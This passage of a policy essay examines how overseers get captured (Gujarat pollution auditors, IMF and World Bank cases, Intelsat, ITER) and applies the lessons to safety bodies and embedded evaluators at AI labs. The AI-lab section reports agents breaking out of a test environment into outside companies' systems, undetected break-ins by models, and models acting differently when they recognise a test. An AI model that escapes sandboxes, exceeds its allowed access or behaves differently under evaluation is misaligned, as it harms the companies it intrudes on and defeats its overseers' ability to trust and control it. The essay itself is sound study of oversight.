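Through the order, the department tried only to reduce what the board's inspectors could learn. It left the board's members, budget and formal independence alone, and the inspectors stayed at their posts. Restricting information in this way can weaken an overseer without any bribe or lie. The board could resist because a statute gave it a right of access and it could complain to a legislature separate from the department. A promise of "appropriate access" would let a lab's management decide what was appropriate, so the founding agreement would need to define the safety body's access with similar precision, including logs, unfinished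 models and the right to speak to engineers without a manager present.

### The Gujarat experiment

All of these cases are limited as evidence because each overseer worked under one set of rules, and nobody can observe what the same people would have done under another. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to making that comparison.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year to measure water and air pollution, and sends the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the bill. The rules looked strict on paper, since an audit firm could not check the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

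Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants in a reformed system that differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
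2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, which covered the cost of doing the work properly.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of each auditor's readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

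Under the old system, plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples. Many auditors evidently skipped some of them. Back-checks at these plants showed that 29% of readings falsely placed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted no attention. This pattern was especially clear for particles in chimney smoke, as the table shows.

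| Plants | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Back-check readings just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. At plants under the old system, auditors reported 7% of particle readings as above the limit, compared with 59% in the back-checks.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors were still not completely honest, since the plants under the reform had far more readings just under the limit than the back-checks justified. Duflo and colleagues also compared the reports of audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed rules. The reform therefore did not work merely by attracting more honest firms. It is also hard to argue that the auditors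 were too close to industry to be impartial, because the same firm could report more truthfully at one plant than at another.

About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others, mainly because the reformed plants discharged less into the water. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, because plants with a small excess had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was below half the limit.

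Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most. The researchers have good reasons to think the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, for instance, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. They tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They also warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

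Auditors in Gujarat earned more for accurate reports, whatever they found, so they had no reason to exaggerate borderline results. A safety body paid for reporting problems might do so. A lab could pay for accuracy in the same way only for tests that a second team can repeat.

### Closeness that helps and closeness that corrupts

The auditors in Gujarat spent about three days a year at each plant. An overseer who works in the building learns far more, but several reforms that would keep it honest would also limit what it learns. Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, focused on this problem in a 1991 article and in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that the conditions that let a regulator and a firm cooperate, such as repeated dealings between the same people and discretion over how to apply the rules, also let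 the firm capture the regulator. Moving inspectors around or taking away their discretion therefore prevents cooperation as well as capture.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that an inspector and a lab's management deal with each other at every release, and that *p* is the chance that the same people will meet again at the next one. If management admits its problems and the inspector is flexible about how to fix them, each side gains 3 per release. If either abuses the other's good faith, it gains 4 once, and from then on mutual suspicion leaves each side with only 1. Honest cooperation lasts if

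3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*)

which holds when *p* is at least one-third. Now let the two sides bury a bad finding together. Suppose this is worth 4 to each of them per release, and cheating on the deal is worth 6 once. By the same reasoning, the corrupt deal lasts when *p* is at least 0.4.

If frequent rotation cuts *p* to 0.2, neither the corrupt deal nor honest cooperation can last. If the same people stay for years and *p* is 0.9, both can last, and the corrupt deal is more rewarding. Only cooperation would last if *p* were between one-third and 0.4, but nobody could set a rotation schedule that precisely, and with other numbers there might be no such range.

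Ayres and Braithwaite proposed leaving the relationship between regulator and firm alone and giving a public interest group access to all the regulator's information, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right to take the firm to court. In the example, if the group discovers half of the buried findings and both sides then get nothing, the corrupt deal is worth 2 on average. That is less than the 3 from honest cooperation, even if the same inspector stays for twenty years.

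The firm may capture the third party as well. Ayres and Braithwaite answered that the position should be open to challenge, so that rivals would be eager to replace a group that had become too lenient. This works less well where secrecy limits who may take part. Few organisations would have both the clearance and the skill to examine an AI lab's tests for dangerous biology. Management might also be less frank with its inspectors if a critic were in the room. It would probably be more frank if the third party read the records afterwards instead of attending every conversation, but the third party would then have to trust that the records were complete.

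### What moves an embedded overseer most

The best evidence is about who hires and pays the inspector. In Gujarat, audit firms that had falsified readings for the plants that paid them reported far more honestly once someone else assigned them to plants, set their fees and checked their work. The Boeing case is consistent with this but has no comparison group. Independent pay is not enough, though, because the nuclear inspectors and bank examiners had it and still failed, either by misreading what they saw or because their own superiors did not want to act. The evidence that friendship with the staff they check corrupts inspectors is weaker, and at the New York Fed it comes mostly from interviews.

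People have probably put too much faith in rotation. Gujarat limited auditors to three years with a plant, but this did not keep them honest, because the plant also chose the next auditor. The NRC's seven-year limit did not help inspectors recognise corrosion.

| Condition | What happened elsewhere | A jointly owned lab's safety body |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls pay and posts | Boeing's certifiers feared for their raises, while independent pay in Gujarat came with more honest reports | Depends on the founding agreement, since the member states could keep this from management |
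| Who hears an objection | Boeing's certifiers raised concerns that never reached the FAA | The same risk if reports pass through management |
| Who controls access | The Energy Department restricted what its safety board could see | Very likely shared, because the tests run on the lab's computers |
| Whether anyone repeats the tests | Back-checks were part of the Gujarat reform | Possible for test results, but not for judgements of risk |
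| Whether the overseer can compare | Gujarat's auditors and the FAA dealt with many plants or programmes | Missing, because there is only one lab |

The founders could copy much of the Gujarat design. With only one lab, they could not assign overseers to organisations at random, but they could draw the reviewers for each release by lot from a pool of specialists in national institutes and pay them from a fund that management did not control. A second team, whose members could never join the first, could repeat a random fifth of the tests without warning. If the first team had softened the results of three tests, the second would have about a 50% chance of repeating at least one of them. If it had softened ten, the chance would be almost 90%. A release with only a handful of important tests would need a larger share of them repeated.

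This would make it harder to hide the finding about dangerous biology, but it would not secure the three-month delay. Gujarat's factories cleaned up only where an honest report was likely to bring a penalty. If the member states had never postponed a release because of a bad result, management would have little reason to repair the safeguards beforehand, even if the safety body's report were accurate.

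## Can the governments that own a lab capture its safety body?

If the member states, instead of management, controlled the safety body's pay and posts, its staff would have less to fear from the director. But they would depend more on governments that funded the lab and might want its next model released quickly.

In the usual account of regulatory capture, an industry wins over a public agency. The member states that own the lab would have interests on both sides, because they would represent some of the public that the safety body protects and would also gain from a lenient review.

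### Owners who give orders

Some would say that owners who direct their own organisation are governing it rather than capturing it. The member states answer to voters, and accepting a risk for a benefit is a normal part of governing. Posner's narrow definition of capture, which leaves out legislatures' own choices, supports this view. If the member states read that a new model helps untrained people with dangerous biology and vote to release it anyway, they may have made a terrible decision, but the safety body has done its job.

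Others would say that a government captures the body when it goes outside the agreed procedure to steer a technical judgement. The member states asked independent experts for that judgement because they could not make it themselves, so a government that privately pressures the experts misleads every other government that relies on their report. The political scientist Randall Stone uses "captured" in roughly this way in *Controlling Institutions*, where he warns that international organisations "captured by the US policy preoccupations of the moment" may lose their legitimacy.

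The founding agreement gives some decisions to the member states and some judgements to the safety body, so one way to tell legitimate government direction from capture is to check whether a government kept to the decisions assigned to it.

| What a member state does | Result of the mandate test |
|---|---|
| Votes for a release after reading an adverse finding | Governing |
| Asks at a board meeting for a second team to repeat a test | Governing |
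| Persuades the others to amend the agreement openly and narrow the body's task | Governing, perhaps unwisely |
| Privately asks a tester to describe a high risk as moderate | Attempted capture |
| Blocks an expert's reappointment because of an adverse finding | Attempted capture, even if the rules allow the veto |

In the last case the government follows the letter of the agreement. But the agreement lets member states appoint experts so that the body is competent, and a government that uses this power to punish a finding defeats that purpose. The test therefore has to cover the purpose of each power as well as the procedure for using it.

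Carpenter and Moss's other conditions still apply, so a private request is capture only if it succeeds and becomes part of a pattern. Member states count as parties under oversight whenever the body judges a release that they want and must approve. The test is weakest at the founding, when the same governments could write a mandate too vague for anyone to breach.

### The understanding behind the written rules

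A harder objection is that every member may know about the private pressure and accept it. Stone (2013) argues in *Informal governance in international organizations* that all international organisations depart to some degree from their formal rules, and do so to protect the interests of powerful states.

His explanation is that a country with good alternatives outside an organisation cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that would badly hurt it, because everyone knows it could leave. Weaker countries can make that promise, so the two groups strike a bargain, which is rarely written down. The weaker members let the powerful one take temporary control when it has strong interests at stake. In return, they get more votes and committee seats than their size would justify, which matter the rest of the time.

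If Stone is right, a small country that joins an AI lab would accept some American or French pressure as a condition of membership, which is a reason to call that pressure governing rather than capture. But people outside the member states have not agreed to it. The bargain also suits a safety body badly, because letting rules give way when a powerful state cares intensely would suspend safety review for the models that matter most.

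Stone also argues that informal influence is easier where officials have wide discretion and work in private. He cites the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency. Its weak executive board and strong management give the United States an informal way to influence decisions. Court-like procedures resist influence better. In World Trade Organization disputes, for example, panels must justify their rulings by legal reasoning, and nobody regards lobbying them as legitimate. A safety body could copy some of this by giving written reasons, following its earlier decisions and refusing private contact with governments while a review is open.

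Stone expects more informality where one member is much stronger than the rest and its interests change suddenly. That describes Forethought's US-led plan better than the European one. Where no single member dominates, he finds that a few large ones negotiate and share the influence. He also notes that the European Union works more informally on security than on trade, and governments would probably treat advanced AI as a security matter.

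Some scholars doubt that power is the main cause. Stone reports that Kleine's study of European Union legislation found that governments departed from the voting rules to accommodate one another's political difficulties at home, while still discouraging unjustified requests for special treatment. A lab's member governments might likewise postpone a release because one of them faced a genuine political problem at home. But the evidence from the IMF fits Stone's account better.

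### Loans for votes

*Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) examines whether the five countries that then held nearly 40% of the IMF's votes used its loans to win support elsewhere. Those countries also care about the United Nations Security Council, where ten of the fifteen members hold temporary two-year seats. Term limits and regional turn-taking decide much of who serves when, so the timing of a country's seat has little to do with its economy. If its chance of a loan rises while it holds the seat, politics is a likely reason.

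Dreher and colleagues examined 197 countries between 1951 and 2004. Countries were in an IMF programme 34% of the time when they were on the Security Council and 28% of the time when they were not. Among low- and middle-income countries, the gap was more than 10 percentage points. Across the whole sample, the gap shrank to 4.2 points when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between countries, but was still statistically significant.

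They never observed a bargain, and an IMF spokesman dismissed some of their individual cases as "anecdotal and circumstantial". But vote trading explains the lending pattern better than publicity does. If a seat on the council raised lending by drawing attention to a country's problems, the extra lending should have continued for a while after the country left, and it did not. The pattern also did not hold during the Cold War for members of NATO or the Warsaw Pact, whose votes were hardly for sale.

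The effect is still modest. Even if the whole six-point gap came from political influence, about five in six of the programmes that council members received would have happened anyway. The size of the loans did not change. Dreher and colleagues suggest this may reflect a limit the institution imposes on its main shareholders. There was also some evidence that council members' loans came with fewer conditions.

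*Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) found that temporary members of the UN Security Council also received more World Bank projects, but not larger loans, in data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2018) found that when council members voted with the United States, its allies received more direct American aid, whereas countries less close to it received IMF loans. Members that voted against it received neither. One explanation is that an international organisation gives political cover for deals that a government would rather not make in its own name.

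Because a safety finding is supposed to be technical and lending is a political decision, the nearest equivalent at the IMF and the World Bank is their rating of the risk that a poor country will be unable to repay its debts. Fixed rules produce a first rating, which staff may override. *Room for discretion* (Lang and Presbitero, 2018) examines every such rating for low-income countries from December 2006 to January 2015 and finds that political interests and bureaucratic incentives both affected the overrides. Countries aligned with the main shareholders were more likely to receive a better rating than the rules implied.

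Removing the staff's discretion would cause other errors. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the rates of false alarms and missed crises in these debt analyses at about one in three each. It also criticises staff's use of judgement as often opaque. For each model, a lab could publish both the result that its fixed capability thresholds imply and the safety body's own result, with written reasons for any difference. This would keep the discretion but make its use less opaque. If security prevented publication, the lab could still give both results to every member state.

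### Agreeing with the largest member

A member state may not need to apply pressure to capture a safety body. The IMF also oversees the governments that own it, by monitoring their economies and warning them of danger. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) concludes that the IMF gave few clear warnings from 2004 to 2007. Its staff largely endorsed the policies and financial practices of the United States and the United Kingdom, where much of the trouble was building up. According to VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama*, the IMF's views on the United States matched those of the Federal Reserve even when strains in the housing market were evident.

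The evaluators blamed "a high degree of groupthink, intellectual capture", poor analytical methods and a general belief that a major crisis in a large rich country was unlikely. They also found that staff had little incentive to voice contrary views. They were less certain about political constraints, which they said only "may have also had some impact".

This resembles Kwak's cultural capture, with a member's central bank in place of an industry. The diagnosis has the same weakness, because economists at the IMF and the Federal Reserve had similar training and could have made the same mistake independently. Shared training alone does not as easily explain how the IMF chose which countries to examine. After the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, it began a regular exercise to identify vulnerable countries but left out the advanced economies, although board members and others asked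 for their inclusion. Staff may have sincerely thought rich countries were safe, but the IMF still did not apply to its most powerful members a test that it applied to others.

Whatever the reason, a lab's founding agreement could address the problem by requiring the same tests for every model, including one that a leading member's defence ministry had ordered and vouched for.

Dominique Strauss-Kahn, who then ran the IMF, called the fund's failure to warn of the financial crisis a "humbling fact", according to Institutional Investor's *Financial Crisis Post-Mortem*. The Independent Evaluation Office could be this blunt because it works independently of management and at arm's length from the executive board. A lab could set up a similar office to review its safety body. But the IMF's office reported more than two years after the worst of the crisis, so a lab's version would be better at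 correcting the safety body's habits than at stopping a particular release.

### How China kept its place in a ranking

The World Bank used to publish *Doing Business*, a yearly ranking of countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared about their rankings and were also the Bank's shareholders. After staff reported irregularities in the data in June 2020, the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's lawyers interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees and reviewed 80,000 documents for their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

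By their account, the Bank was negotiating a capital increase in 2017 and needed the support of large shareholders, including China. Chinese officials told the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and other senior staff that China's ranking of 78th did not reflect its reforms. The ranking team's draft of the next edition put China 85th, and on 16 October one of the team's leaders approved the report for printing with that ranking.

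The next day, Kim's aides met the team's leaders and asked them to calculate how adding Hong Kong's data to China's would change China's rank. It would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected the idea for political reasons and asked for another solution. The team considered using whichever of Beijing and Shanghai scored better, but the same change would have raised other countries as well.

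Finally, a few of the team's leaders looked for individual data points that they could defend changing and that would do the "least damage" elsewhere. They found three, including one about a Chinese law on which experts disagreed. Other countries had no equivalent law, so a more generous reading affected only China. The three changes raised China's score by nearly a point and returned the country to 78th place. A senior director told the investigators that Georgieva thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

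In 2019 the team made a similar change to Saudi Arabia's data, which moved it ahead of Jordan on a list of the countries that had improved most. Machen and colleagues found no evidence that the president's office or board members were involved in that change.

Georgieva, who was head of the IMF by the time the investigators reported, said she fundamentally disagreed with their findings and interpretations about her role. In October 2021 the IMF's executive board concluded after a review that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly, and it kept her in office. Simeon Djankov, the adviser who had approved the changed report, told the investigators he did not remember the email in which he approved it. Kim said he had told China what he told every country that complained, which was to carry out reforms that would improve its score.

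The World Bank's *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business* (2021) announced that the Bank's board had authorised publication of the findings, and the Bank discontinued the Doing Business ranking. Paul Romer, who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, wrote in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the events bore out his warnings about how easily someone could manipulate the rankings.

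Machen and colleagues said they did not mean to imply that officials of any government acted inappropriately. Under the mandate test, a government that complains about its ranking does nothing wrong. If their account is right, the Bank's own management turned the complaint into pressure on the technical team because it feared losing money and support. A country's interest can therefore distort a technical judgement without anyone in its government asking for that.

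A lab's director could easily be in Kim's position. Suppose the safety body wants a three-month delay just as the lab is negotiating its next budget, and the largest contributor remarks that its parliament would be disappointed. Even without an explicit request, the director might start asking the testers which results are open to "reasonable question", the phrase one of the ranking team's leaders used. The founders could require governments to send complaints about a safety finding directly to the safety body, in writing and with copies to the other members, so that management would have no reason to handle them.

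The affair also shows the kind of evidence a later investigator needs. The draft ranking China 85th showed what the team had thought before the meetings. But the investigators could not recover data from mobile phones, because the Bank erased the phones when employees left or upgraded. A lab that wanted to deter this kind of pressure would keep its employees' phone data.

### When one member's company runs the project

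The Bank's managers had to satisfy many shareholders, but at Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that Forethought takes as its model, a company from one member country ran the system. Congress created COMSAT, a private American company, in 1962 to build a global network with other countries. The US president appointed three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT managed the system for Intelsat's first 15 years and cast the American votes on the governing committee.

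Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats Intelsat's voting rules as a real check on the United States. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. If members had not agreed on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the extra share needed fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the United States could then go ahead with only their support.

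In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. This may be because they agreed, or because COMSAT proposed only what it knew would pass. Stone warns that voting rules are a poor guide to influence in organisations that rarely hold contested votes.

Some choices came before any vote. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the founding members signed their agreement. The US government also wanted, and got, satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, partly because they needed only simple ground stations, which suited the American military and would help the network reach developing countries. The choice served many poorer countries well, and the United States was open about wanting it, so it was not capture. But it shows how early a leading member can settle a technical question.

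If an American contractor built AGI under Forethought's plan, the United States would have similar advantages. Washington could influence the lab through the company's licences, defence contracts and security clearances, without going through the governing board. If the safety body relied on the contractor for logs and computing power, its access would also depend indirectly on Washington. Even with a neutral board, the body could receive an incomplete account of the model.

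Intelsat's members corrected the imbalance slowly. The permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and transferred management to Intelsat itself, in a transition that lasted until 1979. Forethought suggests that the United States might again trade long-term influence for control over important early decisions. That trade would be much riskier for a lab, because the lab might build its most dangerous models within a few years. The other members could insist that the safety body have its own access to the models from the first day, even if they let one country's company manage everything else for a while.

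### An authority that the owners do not control

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is overseen by a regulator that its owners did not create. The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States own the project together. International organisations are usually immune from much of their host country's law, but ITER's founding agreement requires it to follow French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing, so France's nuclear regulator decides whether ITER may take certain steps.

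In January 2022 the regulator declined to let ITER begin welding together the sections of the reactor's main vessel, a step that would have been hard to undo. It wanted better answers on several points, including how well the building would shield people from radiation. ITER's members could not reverse that decision by voting on its council, because the regulator's authority came from French law.

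This is a single case, and it had favourable conditions. The regulator also oversaw France's nuclear power stations, so it had its own experts, established standards and many other sites for comparison. It did not depend on ITER for its budget or its staff's careers. An AI regulator in the host country would have fewer of these advantages. It might never have examined a model as capable as the lab's, and the science of testing such models is much less settled than that of radiation shielding.

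The other owners would also have to trust the host. No country had a commercial fusion industry to protect in 2022, so ITER's members had little reason to suspect that France was holding back a competitor. A country that hosted an AI lab might have AI companies of its own. Its regulator could delay the lab's releases to benefit those companies, or the government could make the regulator more lenient because it wanted the jobs and prestige the lab brought.

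One compromise would be to let regulators from several member states examine the safety evidence, and to let any two of them stop a release if they agree. That would make it harder for the host to obstruct a rival, and harder for any one government to push an unsafe model through by pressuring its own regulator. It would also mean sharing dangerous test results more widely.

### When members check each other and when they agree

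Governments can press for more caution as well as less. A member that wants the lab to stay ahead of an outside competitor would press for speed. Another might oppose a release that would help a rival member's companies, and would probably present this as a safety concern. The mandate test treats both alike. A government that pushes a tester to call a moderate risk high has interfered as much as one that pushes for a lower rating, although outsiders are less likely to object because the result looks cautious.

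| Situation | What the member states want | Do they check each other? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab is racing an outside competitor | All want a quick release | Hardly |
| The lab is over budget and expects revenue from the model | All want a quick release | Hardly |
| The release would help one member's companies against another's | They disagree | Yes, if both can examine the evidence |
| One member wants the model for its security services | Others may be suspicious | Only if secrecy does not keep them from the tests |

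Disagreement among the member governments helps protect the safety body because each side has a reason to look for the other's interference. A government that wants a model released would search the safety body's report for exaggerated risks, and a government that opposes the release would search it for omissions. As in Becker's model of competing pressure groups, the outcome would depend on their relative strength, so a small country's objection may count for little against a member that can block decisions alone. Opposing pressures also do not guarantee an accurate finding.

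Members can also settle their disagreement by trading favours on other matters. Dreher and colleagues' evidence suggests that governments trade favours in one organisation for votes in another. A government that opposed a release might drop its objection in return for a trade concession or a larger share of the lab's computing power. The only owner defending the finding about dangerous biology would then have stopped doing so, for reasons unrelated to biology.

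Unanimity is even more worrying when most of the danger falls on people outside the member states. In the earlier example, a three-month delay would cost €2 billion in lost benefits and avoid €10 billion of expected harm. If all the lost benefits would have gone to the member states, they would gain from waiting only if more than a fifth of the harm would fall on them. The seven countries behind the European Future AI Initiative have about 3% of the world's population and little more than a tenth of its economic output. If the harm were spread in proportion to either, owners like these could vote unanimously for a release that left the world €8 billion worse off on average.

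Governments care about more than their own costs, and a pandemic in which their lab had a part would damage them in ways not counted in these figures. But rivalry among the seven would not correct the error if each expected to gain more than it lost. An outsider would have to see the finding and have the right to object. Candidates include non-member governments and the World Health Organization, provided they had no stake in the lab's profits.

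To handle the remaining pressure, the founders could give governments a legitimate way to get what they want. Member states could have the power to overrule the safety body by a recorded vote, with published reasons, but not to change its finding. A powerful member with an urgent interest could then obtain the release it wants without asking anyone to change a risk rating. If Stone is right that such members will not accept rules that ignore their strongest interests, this would be safer than leaving them to find a back channel.

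However, a government that wanted to avoid blame would still find it more convenient to call the director quietly than to vote publicly to release a model that experts considered dangerous. The recorded vote would therefore need to be paired with a log, open to all members, of every contact between governments and the safety body. A powerful country might refuse to join on those terms, and the other founders would then learn, before spending any money, how much independence it would accept.

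## What have AI companies' safety bodies and evaluators shown so far?

Private AI companies have had internal safety bodies since 2023, and in the autumn of 2026 two companies began letting outside evaluators work on site. Most of these arrangements are only weeks old, and the companies control much of what the public learns about them. But they offer the only direct evidence of how overseers fare inside labs that build the most advanced AI models.

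### Officers and committees

OpenAI announced an internal Safety Advisory Group in late 2023, in the first version of its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The group could only advise the company's leaders. In 2024 the board of directors added a Safety and Security Committee. Its first members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose plans it would review. He left the committee within months, and it gained the authority to delay a release. It now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

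Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, appointed a single Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability and whether to release it. The first two officers were co-founders of the company.

A co-founder may be an excellent judge of risk but is already part of management, so management does not need to win them over. Such an officer would also count as management at a jointly owned lab. OpenAI's board committee is closer to a safety body, although the public sees little of its work.

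California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's response to that act and to the European Union's code of practice. The act does not require an audit, so outside assessors have mostly depended on invitations from the companies.

### Testing by invitation

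OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. One regular tester is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described METR's first arrangements with companies as informal pilots and called for formal commitments on access. By 2025 METR was reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports using internal documents and staff interviews. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models, and METR could disclose a company's non-public information only with that company's approval.

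Outside evaluators often saw a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally for months before then, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, which nobody had noticed at the time (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*). A safety body that examined only finished models would have had no reason to check those records.

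### Who may see what, and who may publish it

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since made quite different arrangements.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people with office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk staff | No approval needed, but Anthropic may make narrowly defined redactions |
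| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, limited to agreed claims, models and periods | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models and selected internal evaluations | Editorial control, subject to redactions, but no results on internal-only models |

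Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the qualities an evaluator needs, including holding no equity in the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted much more control over publication, so the evaluators seem to have won some concessions by negotiating.

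Of the evaluators in the table, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, would be the most likely to find that untrained people can get help with dangerous biology, and it has the least freedom to publish. Caution is reasonable because a detailed report could help somebody make a pathogen. But requiring a company's approval also lets the company withhold the conclusion along with the dangerous details. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's rights after the current review.

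At OpenAI, Apollo's staff may speak only with employees the company has approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Other employees can approach the evaluators, who must then involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. No evaluator can read OpenAI employees' internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

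Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. He also quotes a condition that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer informally admitted that the quick fix to a model's safeguards had failed and OpenAI would not confirm it, an evaluator would need other evidence to publish it, though she could report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

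The most useful part of these agreements is the evaluator's right to describe the limits of its own work. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says it will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It will also give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. A safety body with the same rights could reveal that management had withheld logs, even if it never obtained them.

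These rights would not protect employees who talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, an approved list of contacts would make a cautious employee hesitate.

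### Who pays, and in what currency

Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic said in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and several evaluators had argued in an open letter against such commercial ties, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

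The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron, where it earned $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in the year before the energy company collapsed. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. There is no evidence that Accenture will be lenient, but a harsh report could put at risk its other work for the same client as well as the fee for the report.

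METR and Transluce refuse payment from the companies they assess. But METR accepts free use of their models, which it needs for its evaluations and also uses for research and engineering, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Access matters even more, because evaluators can't do their work without it. The companies choose which evaluators to invite and whether to invite them again, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who come. This resembles the old system in Gujarat, where factories picked their own pollution auditors, although METR's reputation depends on readers who would notice if it became too lenient.

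Goodfire, the fourth evaluator at OpenAI, studies the inner workings of AI models, and its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### An accord without an enforcer

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and it does not settle who should pay the auditor or how much the auditor should see.

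The accord may even have made Altman's earlier promise easier to forget. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the new arrangements as support for the company's commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of access like an employee's. The same might happen at an international lab if its founders agreed on a vague standard after some of them had promised a strict one.

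### Four episodes and the standard of proof

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Critics could fairly say that a safety rule had given way to commercial pressure.

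Yet it is hard to call this regulatory capture, because Anthropic wrote the rule itself and had no outside overseer to win over. A critic could still allege capture inside the company by showing that the people responsible for upholding the policy objected and that management wore them down. Whether the change went against the public interest is also disputed, since pausing alone might let a less careful competitor move ahead. The episode is better evidence about how long voluntary rules last.

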